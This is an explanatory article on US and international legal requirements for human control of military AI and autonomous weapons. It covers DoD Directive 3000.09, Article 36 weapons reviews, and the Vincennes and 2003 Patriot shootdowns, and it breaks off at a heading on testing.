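# Legal requirements for human control and review of military AI systems

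## What human control of a military AI system means

Legal requirements for human control of military AI set how far people must approve, supervise and be able to stop weapons and targeting software, how thoroughly armed forces must test them, and who is responsible for the results. These systems range from missile interceptors to programs that sort intelligence and suggest whom to strike. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, set out its policy in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, explains that US policy allows weapons that pick their own targets under certain conditions, although a number of news reports have said it forbids them.

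### One strike, step by step

An attack on a single target has roughly five steps: detect, identify, decide, fire, and assess. Armed forces often divide it into six: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Software can do part of the work at every step, and how much is left for a person varies widely.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, published an account of one such strike in 2026. In it, a recommendation appears on a commander's screen at 02:47. The target is one of seven on a list that the operations centre has been working through since the previous shift.

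Detection was automated first. Drones, radars and intercepts produce more data than analysts can look at, so software flags what might matter. People choose where to search and what to search for, then mostly monitor the software.

The next step was to identify the target. An intelligence cell from an allied country had spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits, and the ally's model gave the identification a confidence score of 0.94. A person can check an identification against evidence that did not pass through the model, if such evidence exists and there is time to look at it.

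The commander had ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer had thirty seconds to advise. The commander could have refused, but approved. This was a real human decision, but it depended on two earlier steps. The commander, who had never met any of the analysts, could question those steps but could hardly redo them.

After firing, software may steer the weapon or, in some designs, choose among the objects it finds. A person can still call the weapon off, but only over a working data link, which an enemy can jam. In the last step, software can compare images from before and after the strike. People decide whether to strike again and, if the result was wrong, try to find out which step failed. The Cove calls for units to record the model, its confidence score and the checks people made, so that investigators can use these records.

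### Types of system

The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, classifies weapons by what the operator does, and hardly at all by how sophisticated the technology is.

Once activated, an **autonomous weapon system** can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such weapons are older than the current debate. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars by itself, arguably meets the definition, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the US law and policy journal Just Security.

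An **operator-supervised system** is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop before it does unacceptable damage. It can fire without anyone's permission. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission, with an operator who can step in if something goes wrong.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may perform other tasks by itself, such as tracking targets, timing the shot and homing in. For example, a pilot largely controlled earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US munition that circles before it dives, until the final dive. Software could then pursue the selected target even if the link to the pilot failed.

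Under the 2023 Directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific group", but a model of tank does not. In a harder case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt single tanks across the area, it is uncertain whether the original human selection still covers those tanks.

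A **decision-support system** finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but does not fire weapons. The best-known example is Israel's Lavender. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan 2026) describes Lavender as combining data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. Analysts then examine the names, and more senior intelligence officers choose whom to target. The Israeli military calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is autonomous. Such software on its own is not a weapon, so the 2023 Directive does not cover it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close that gap by treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right.

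Much of the public argument uses another vocabulary, in which a person stands somewhere relative to a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service matches the two sets of terms:

- **In the loop** corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons. The weapon waits until a person has selected the target.
- **On the loop** corresponds to operator-supervised weapons. The weapon goes ahead unless a person stops it.
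- **Out of the loop** corresponds to autonomous weapons that no one supervises.

A decision-support system leaves a human in the loop by design, though the phrase is no measure of how hard that human looks.

These labels describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius drone finds a possible target, the operator makes the final call. That puts the operator in the loop, although the company sells the drone as needing a person only on the loop. A weapon can also be used with less human control than its maker describes. The Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator performs its strikes, but some analysts concluded from a United Nations report on the Libyan civil war that forces there had let it attack without a data link. The maker disputes this.

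The legal standards do not correspond exactly to having a human in the loop. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) stresses that this does not mean a human in the loop. Many states want the phrase "meaningful human control" in a treaty, but it has no agreed definition.

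### Four things that "control" can mean

People often use the word "control" for four different requirements in rules on military AI. The rules may require a human decision, meaning that a person chooses or approves the target. They may require a means of override, so that a person can stop the system once it is running. They may also require reliability proven in trials under realistic conditions, or a named person who is accountable for the result.

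Official texts distinguish some of these. The AI principles in the 2023 Directive cover personnel responsibility, system testing and the ability to switch systems off under separate headings. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, defines "reliability" as performing as required without failure under given conditions, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

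An invented example shows how far the four can come apart. Suppose four armies buy the same radar-hunting drone.

- In the first army an officer picks each radar and orders the launch. The drone has no data link after that, nobody has tested it against decoys, and the unit keeps no record of which officer gave the order. This army has a human decision and nothing else.
- In the second, the drone picks its own targets while an operator holds an abort switch. There have been no trials, and no regulation makes anyone responsible. It has an override only.
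- The third army has flown the drone in hundreds of realistic trials, and it struck nothing but radars. Nobody selects the targets, nobody can recall the drone, and nobody answers for it. It has reliability only.
- In the fourth, a colonel has signed for whatever the drone hits. She does not choose the targets, cannot call off an attack and has seen no test results. What this army has is someone to blame.

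All four could tell a parliament that their drone is under human control. An override is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it, which is why the Directive defines operator-supervised systems as those an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The 2026 memorandum keeps commanders and heads of agencies accountable. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes in its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

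### The law of war and the review of new weapons

Three duties apply to every attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected concrete military advantage. Precautions in attack require planners and commanders to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

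These duties appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and in customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. Because the duties fall on people, someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to make the judgments in advance for everything the weapon might meet, which is much easier over open sea than in a town. The duty to cancel comes closest to a general legal requirement for an override, but it applies only when cancelling is feasible, and the Protocol does not require an abort switch.

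Article 36 of the same treaty requires a legal review before a weapon is used in combat. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewers can approve the weapon, block it, demand changes or restrict how forces may use it. In its factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks them to examine both the design and the expected use, and to repeat the review if a state later modifies the weapon. The ICRC also holds that every party needs a permanent, mandatory procedure, but Buchan thinks an ad hoc committee or a single official with the right legal expertise can be enough.

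As treaty law, Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are parties to the Protocol. The United States took full part in the negotiations and signed the Protocol on 12 December 1977 (American Branch of the International Law Association, 2015), but never ratified it. It still reviews weapons, and the Department of Defense's 2023 Directive requires a review for the purchase or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. However, the US government treats these reviews as its own policy and has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel, which is also outside the treaty, takes a similar position. Membership is also a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons, since Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than twenty countries known to do so.

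AI makes legal review harder. Good test results may not show why a neural network correctly distinguishes soldiers from civilians, so nobody can be sure it will keep doing so in a new setting. A system that keeps learning may also come to differ from the version the lawyers reviewed. Buchan would require a new review when the weapon changes materially or the state's obligations under international law change, but sees no duty to review continuously. Australia's defence department wants reviews to continue throughout an autonomous weapon's life.

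Views also differ on which systems need legal review. Buchan argues that Lavender needs one because it feeds directly into targeting, which makes it a "means of warfare". The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a similar American tool could go into service without a review. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether it had been reviewed, since states usually keep these reviews secret.

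### Which rules bind, and who can change them

The rules on human control appear in six kinds of document, which the table ranks from strongest to weakest from the point of view of the United States.

| Source | Whom it binds | Who can change it, and how quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that have joined | The parties together, usually over years |
| Statute | Everyone under US law, including the President | Congress, normally with the President's signature, over months |
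| Presidential memorandum | Executive agencies | The President alone, in a day |
| Department directive | The Pentagon's own staff and forces | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, in a day if they wish |
| Contract term | The government and the company | Both by agreement; the government can usually end the contract |
| Political declaration | Nobody, in law | Any state can drop its endorsement at any time |

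A weaker source cannot permit what a stronger one forbids, but the ranking is imperfect. American courts treat treaties and statutes as equals and generally follow the later one, even if that puts the country in breach of the treaty under international law. A company can also sue over a contract, whereas the 2026 memorandum expressly gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court.

Treaties take a long time to make or leave. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, in a forum that works by consensus. A state leaving Additional Protocol I must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting is over.

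The most important statute here is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, named for the fiscal year it covers. The armed services committees of the House and the Senate each write a draft. Each chamber amends and passes its own version, and negotiators from both agree on a single text, often in December. Both chambers vote on that text, and it becomes law when the President signs it or two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

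A clause can be dropped at any of these stages. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) appeared in July, when the rules had passed only a committee and were not binding. That autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such limits in the fiscal 2027 act. Even an enacted clause may expire. One requirement to report on autonomous weapons lasts only until the end of 2029.

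Presidents and defence secretaries can act much faster. In NSPM-11, President Trump rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive, and required a review every year after that. The 2012 version had been in force for more than ten years, and CSIS notes that the Directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A defence secretary who changes it must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days, but does not need their consent. Congress could end that freedom by writing the Directive's requirements into statute, an option the Congressional Research Service put to members in April 2026.

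Contract terms last only as long as both sides want the contract. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in February 2026 the President ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

Political declarations are the easiest to join. The State Department issued a legally non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later.

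## Air defence accidents and the first US directive, 1988 to 2012

Armed forces accepted automatic fire in air and missile defence decades before they had a written policy on autonomy, because the attacker determines how much time there is to respond. A missile flying at close to the speed of sound covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. If it flies so low that a ship's radar detects it only at fifteen nautical miles, the crew has roughly ninety seconds to notice it, identify it, decide what to do and hit it, and less time for each missile if several arrive at once.

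The US Navy addressed this problem with Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles and can track many targets at once. The Army built Patriot, a land-based missile battery that entered service in 1984. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

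Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where it was unlikely to hit anything else. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and airliners, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army kept relying on it afterwards.

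### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, was flying towards the ship. It had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew said and did. Times below are in Greenwich Mean Time and distances are in nautical miles.

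| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new contact 47 miles away, sending a code of the type airliners use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | The same code; 6,160 feet and climbing, at 34 miles | The identification supervisor announces a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | About 7,000 feet, at 29 miles | The ship reports that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge |
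| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, at 20 miles | The captain holds fire; radio warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, then 12,000 at 14 | A petty officer starts to report that the aircraft is descending; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet, at 10 miles | The captain turns the firing key |

The false military code probably came from the airfield at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the aircraft on his screen as it left, but the device that reads identification codes did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds the device stayed pointed at the airfield, where it may have picked up the code of a parked military aircraft.

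The reported descent never happened. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, which appeared only as a number on individual consoles. His air-warfare officer had one of these consoles in front of him but passed on the report without checking it. The officer testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, already sure he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously fitted the numbers to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

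The crew launched the missiles manually. A supervisor had to press a button and Captain Rogers had to turn a key, which he could have refused to do until the last moment. He had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, but he spent much of that time watching the gunboats. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

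Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He blamed stress and lack of time, and said that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. The senior officers who reviewed his findings disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, and sent a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single error had been decisive, since the aircraft was closing in and ignoring warnings. He held Iran mainly responsible, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

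Crowe's argument had some merit, but the captain of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. However, his ship was not in a gun battle, and the airliner was not heading for it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, two days into the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The computer had applied very broad criteria, based on missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land.

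The crew sent the automatic radio query used to identify an aircraft as friend or foe, and received no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

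The crew had about a minute to decide, and could have held fire. The RAF's board of inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal reported that these operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor.

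The US and British inquiries differed in emphasis. The US inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves, training and the computer's criteria.

After this accident, commanders added a safeguard, which failed on 2 April. Units put their launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

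That day Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile. Hawley attributes this false track to electromagnetic interference. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command as finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". According to Central Command, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

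Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, the tactical director, who was the officer in charge, said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired at once. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker guided it to the F/A-18 instead, killing White.

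The crews could have kept the launchers on standby or aborted after launch. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details.

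The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record across the whole war. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly succeeded each time. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries tracking that traffic, even a very rare error was likely to occur. The board criticised the friend-or-foe equipment, the poor links between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. It recommended more operator control.

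After the second shootdown, during the 2003 campaign and before these findings, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

### What the crews had learned to trust

The Vincennes crew relied on one another more than on the Aegis system. Rogers usually did not read his own console because he thought his operators were better at it. Crowe defended this, arguing that no captain can check every report in battle. He also pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to tell aircraft types apart. During training near the Philippines, the crew had practised picking attackers out of ordinary air traffic. They had also done three exercises on when they could fire, but an early deployment made them miss two others designed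 for the Gulf. Fogarty still judged the training adequate, but wanted future exercises to include drones flying like airliners.

Patriot crews had learned to trust the computer's classification. They trained on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley reports that the Army's board criticised the training for rote drills, and Patriot's developers and users for "blind faith in technology". He had warned about overreliance in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the 1991 war, the Army nevertheless reduced its crews' training and experience.

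Aegis crews can also mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, as Patriot crews did. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg did this in December 2024 and shot down an F/A-18 over the Red Sea, The Washington Times (2025) reported; both aviators ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes an investigation that found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup", meaning too few people on the ship challenged the mistake.

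In 1988 the crew misread correct data, while in 2003 the operators accepted the computer's errors. Neither requiring a person to decide nor requiring people to follow the computer's classification would therefore have prevented all of these accidents. It is also unclear whether a fully automatic Aegis would have spared Flight 655. The system had the correct altitude but could not recognise an airliner, and rules written for that day might well have treated an unresponsive aircraft approaching the ship as hostile.

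The Patriot cases are better evidence of what makes a human override effective. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide but little independent information. The tactical director misunderstood what would happen when he lifted a working safeguard. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and that people are bad at watching a system for long periods and then making a sudden decision.

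This evidence does not show how often an override works, because boards of inquiry investigate shootdowns but rarely cases in which a crew correctly held fire. A reporter quoted in the AI Incident Database was in a Patriot command post in 2003 when a technician from the manufacturer burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" If that crew held fire, its decision would not appear among the accidents. Experiments on automation bias can count both correct and mistaken decisions, but their participants are not in danger.

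### The 2012 Directive

Air defences had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. On 21 November 2012, the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first policy on autonomy across all weapons. The directive does not mention Aegis or Patriot. Its stated aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force that damages people or things the operators did not intend to target. The failures it lists include human error, software errors, jamming and poor interaction between people and machines.

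The Pentagon was not trying to stop the military use of autonomy. When the Directive appeared, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon a few months earlier to use autonomy "more aggressively".

The 2012 version had the same three classes of weapon as the 2023 version, though it called operator-supervised systems "human-supervised". Homing missiles that lock on after launch counted as semi-autonomous if tactics maximised the chance that the seeker would detect only the chosen target.

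The 2012 Directive covered these weapons from design to use, whether or not they were lethal. It excluded cyber operations, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance.

Every weapon in its scope had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the text did not define. Other duties were more specific, and several matched what had gone wrong in 1988 and 2003:

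- Displays had to be easy for trained operators to understand, give feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- A weapon that could not finish an engagement in the time its operators intended had to stop or ask for more human input.
- The armed services had to test weapons realistically, including after software changes, and certify that operators understood what the systems could do.

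Three kinds of weapon could go through the ordinary approval process. The first was semi-autonomous weapons, provided that those on unmanned craft did not select new targets if communications failed. The second was supervised autonomous weapons defending crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that they did not select humans as targets. The third was autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot fall into the second group, so the weapons in these accidents needed no special approval, although the requirements for design, testing and training still applied.

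Any other system needed a senior review, in which the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they checked the design, safety features, test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they checked for test results, adequate training and a completed legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive these requirements, except the legal review.

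An amendment of 8 May 2017 changed only organisational titles and references.

### Why people took it for a ban

US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, but the 2012 directive is easy to misread that way, and the Congressional Research Service has had to correct the mistake. The directive's list of uses exempt from senior review includes no lethal autonomous weapons for attack, and the supervised defensive systems on the list are not allowed to target people. The phrase "human judgment" also sounds like a requirement that a person approve each shot.

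Officials with a project to propose may have thought the review was closed to them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the old version of the directive did not explain how to go through the process or whom to ask. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the same publication that no weapon had yet needed the review.

But the 2012 Directive did not prohibit any kind of autonomous weapon, and the three officials could approve even one that selects people as targets. Review did not begin until a weapon was about to enter formal development, so laboratory work and early experiments could go ahead without it. The Pentagon reissued the Directive in January 2023 with what its policy official Michael Horowitz called relatively minor clarifications, and he said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".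 Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, who wanted a ban, likewise said that the 2023 version was "not a policy of self-restraint".

The 2019 statement does not explain why no weapon had been through the review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. The first explanation is plausible, since even the most advanced US programmes were still experimental in early 2023. When campaigners asked the Pentagon that January how it had used the process, it declined to comment on specific weapons.

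## What the 2023 Pentagon directive requires

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 replaced the 2012 text and is 24 pages long, up from 15, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributed the update to a decade of change in the department and the world, and to internal deadlines for reissuing directives. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that the core of the policy stayed the same.

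As far as public reporting shows, the 2023 directive is still the latest version. The White House memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for an update, and in late July Just Security described that update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, though no official source confirms that it missed the deadline.

The 2023 directive applies to every part of the Pentagon and covers a weapon from its design to its use in combat. It does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, or the police and border agencies, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch pointed out in a 2023 review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It also does not bind foreign buyers of American weapons, whose purchases go through existing export checks.

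The 2023 directive keeps the 2012 version's exclusions, including those for cyber operations, mines and unarmed drones. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The new text also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, and therefore most decision-support software.

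### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's first policy clause keeps the 2012 standard. Weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's requirement for human judgment over the use of force is narrower than it may sound. The weapon must be designed to allow that judgment, while other clauses cover training people to exercise it. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment can come hours before the shot, from someone far away. "The use of force" can also mean the decision to send a weapon into an area. For example, a commander might study a valley, conclude that the only vehicles there are enemy armour, and release a munition to search for targets for half an hour. She has exercised judgment over the use of force, although she never sees the tank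 that the munition destroys.

The 2023 Directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but it doesn't define an "appropriate" level of human judgment. Human Rights Watch objected that neither this version nor the earlier one makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also criticised the Pentagon for deleting several references to "control", a word that in its view covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm.

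An unnamed Pentagon official answered the second criticism at a briefing for campaigners on 30 January 2023. He said that the drafters had removed the word "control" for "technical accuracy", because it had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from "judgment". He said it was cleaner to concentrate on the continuing requirement for appropriate judgment, but his explanation did not define "judgment".

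In a 2016 statement that Just Security describes, the US Mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Scharre (2023) led the drafting of the 2012 version. In his line-by-line commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, he calls the phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations and writes that changing it would have been very significant.

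The diplomats had a reasonable case for flexibility. Requiring a person to approve every shot would prohibit the automatic modes that ships use against volleys of missiles, and "meaningful human control", the term Human Rights Watch prefers, has no agreed definition either. These points explain why the text does not prescribe one level of human judgment for all weapons, but the drafters could still have listed what the level depends on, such as the time available, the surroundings and how the weapon might fail.

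The 2023 Directive only partly specifies who decides whether a weapon's design allows appropriate judgment. When a weapon needs senior review, three named officials must verify that it does. For other weapons, the service that builds them decides through the ordinary acquisition process. The Directive does not require the officials or the services to publish their reasons. Outsiders have no body of decisions from which to learn what "appropriate" has meant, whereas lawyers can learn what "reasonable" means from court judgments.

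### Limits on time, area and target

The 2012 version required a weapon to complete an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

The directive sets no maximum area or duration. The limits are whatever the commander and operator intend, so an admiral could comply while using an armed underwater drone to hunt submarines across a whole sea for a month, provided that the drone stayed in that sea and stopped when the month ended.

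Other clauses set the limits on targets. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon restricts what it may attack. When an autonomous weapon needs senior review, the officials must check that its design and the plan for using it account for risks to "non-targets", a requirement Scharre calls new and important.

Human Rights Watch feared that another change had narrowed the protection. The 2012 directive defined an "unintended engagement" as force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that the operators had not meant to target, and the 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. The group thought the new wording could exclude a strike that hit the intended target but also wrecked something civilians depend on. The Pentagon official replied that the drafters had wanted to broaden the term. The group's concern seems overstated, since the 2023 definition also includes unacceptable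 collateral damage.

A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits must end it or get further input from an operator before continuing. If the radio link is down, the weapon must end the engagement.

The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from choosing new targets when the communications link failed. The 2023 Directive drops that sentence but keeps most of its effect, because a semi-autonomous weapon may still engage only what an operator has selected, even when its link is jammed. A drone designed to start picking targets once it loses contact has an autonomous mode and normally needs senior review.

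The old sentence may therefore have been redundant, but it made clear what engineers should build. Jamming gives them a strong reason to build the opposite, a weapon that can select its own targets when it loses contact with its operator. According to Just Security, Russia's V2U munition, deployed in February 2025, can operate where radio control is impossible and can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself. A similar US weapon could lawfully continue towards a target its operator had already chosen. It could look for a new one only if the Pentagon had approved it as an autonomous weapon, and only within the limits its commander had set.

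### Displays, switches and operators

Trained operators must be able to readily understand a weapon's controls. The 2023 version adds, as an example, that the display can clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot tactical director lacked or overlooked this information in April 2003.

The display must also give "transparent feedback on system status". Another new requirement is that "relevant personnel" be able to inspect, audit and explain the technology and the data behind it. Scharre links this to deep learning, which took off in 2012 and often produces systems whose workings are hard to explain. The directive does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, or whether the relevant personnel include the operator.

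Operators also need clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions, but they need not be able to recall every weapon after launch. A munition with no data link could comply if its crew knew how to arm it and disarm it before launch. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, have an override that works in time.

The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment and use the weapon lawfully. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations, including what an enemy might do to it. Commanders in the field may use a weapon only in ways that fit its design, testing and approval.

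### The AI Ethical Principles

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles for all of the Pentagon's AI. The 2023 Directive reprints them and makes clear that they apply to weapons, which Scharre says had been unclear.

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
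- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, with methods and data that others can audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The last principle comes closest to a general requirement for an off switch. It covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and it applies after deployment. But it does not specify whether a person or the software must disengage the weapon, or how quickly. A munition whose communications are jammed could perhaps satisfy it by detecting a fault and diving into empty ground. A munition that could do neither would be hard to describe as governable.

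The principles also apply only to weapons that use AI, a term the Directive's glossary does not define. An older air-defence computer that classifies aircraft by fixed rules might fall outside them, but it would still have to meet the requirements on judgment, testing and displays.

The Directive relies on the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for putting the principles into practice. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must turn the principles and the plan into "concrete, testable requirements". Without these, a tester cannot decide whether a weapon is, for example, equitable.

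The principles are still part of the 2023 Directive and apply to weapons for as long as it is in force. But the Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that a Pentagon order on "any lawful use" of vendors' AI models implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The update that President Trump ordered in June could also remove or rewrite the principles.

### Testing, and testing again after changes

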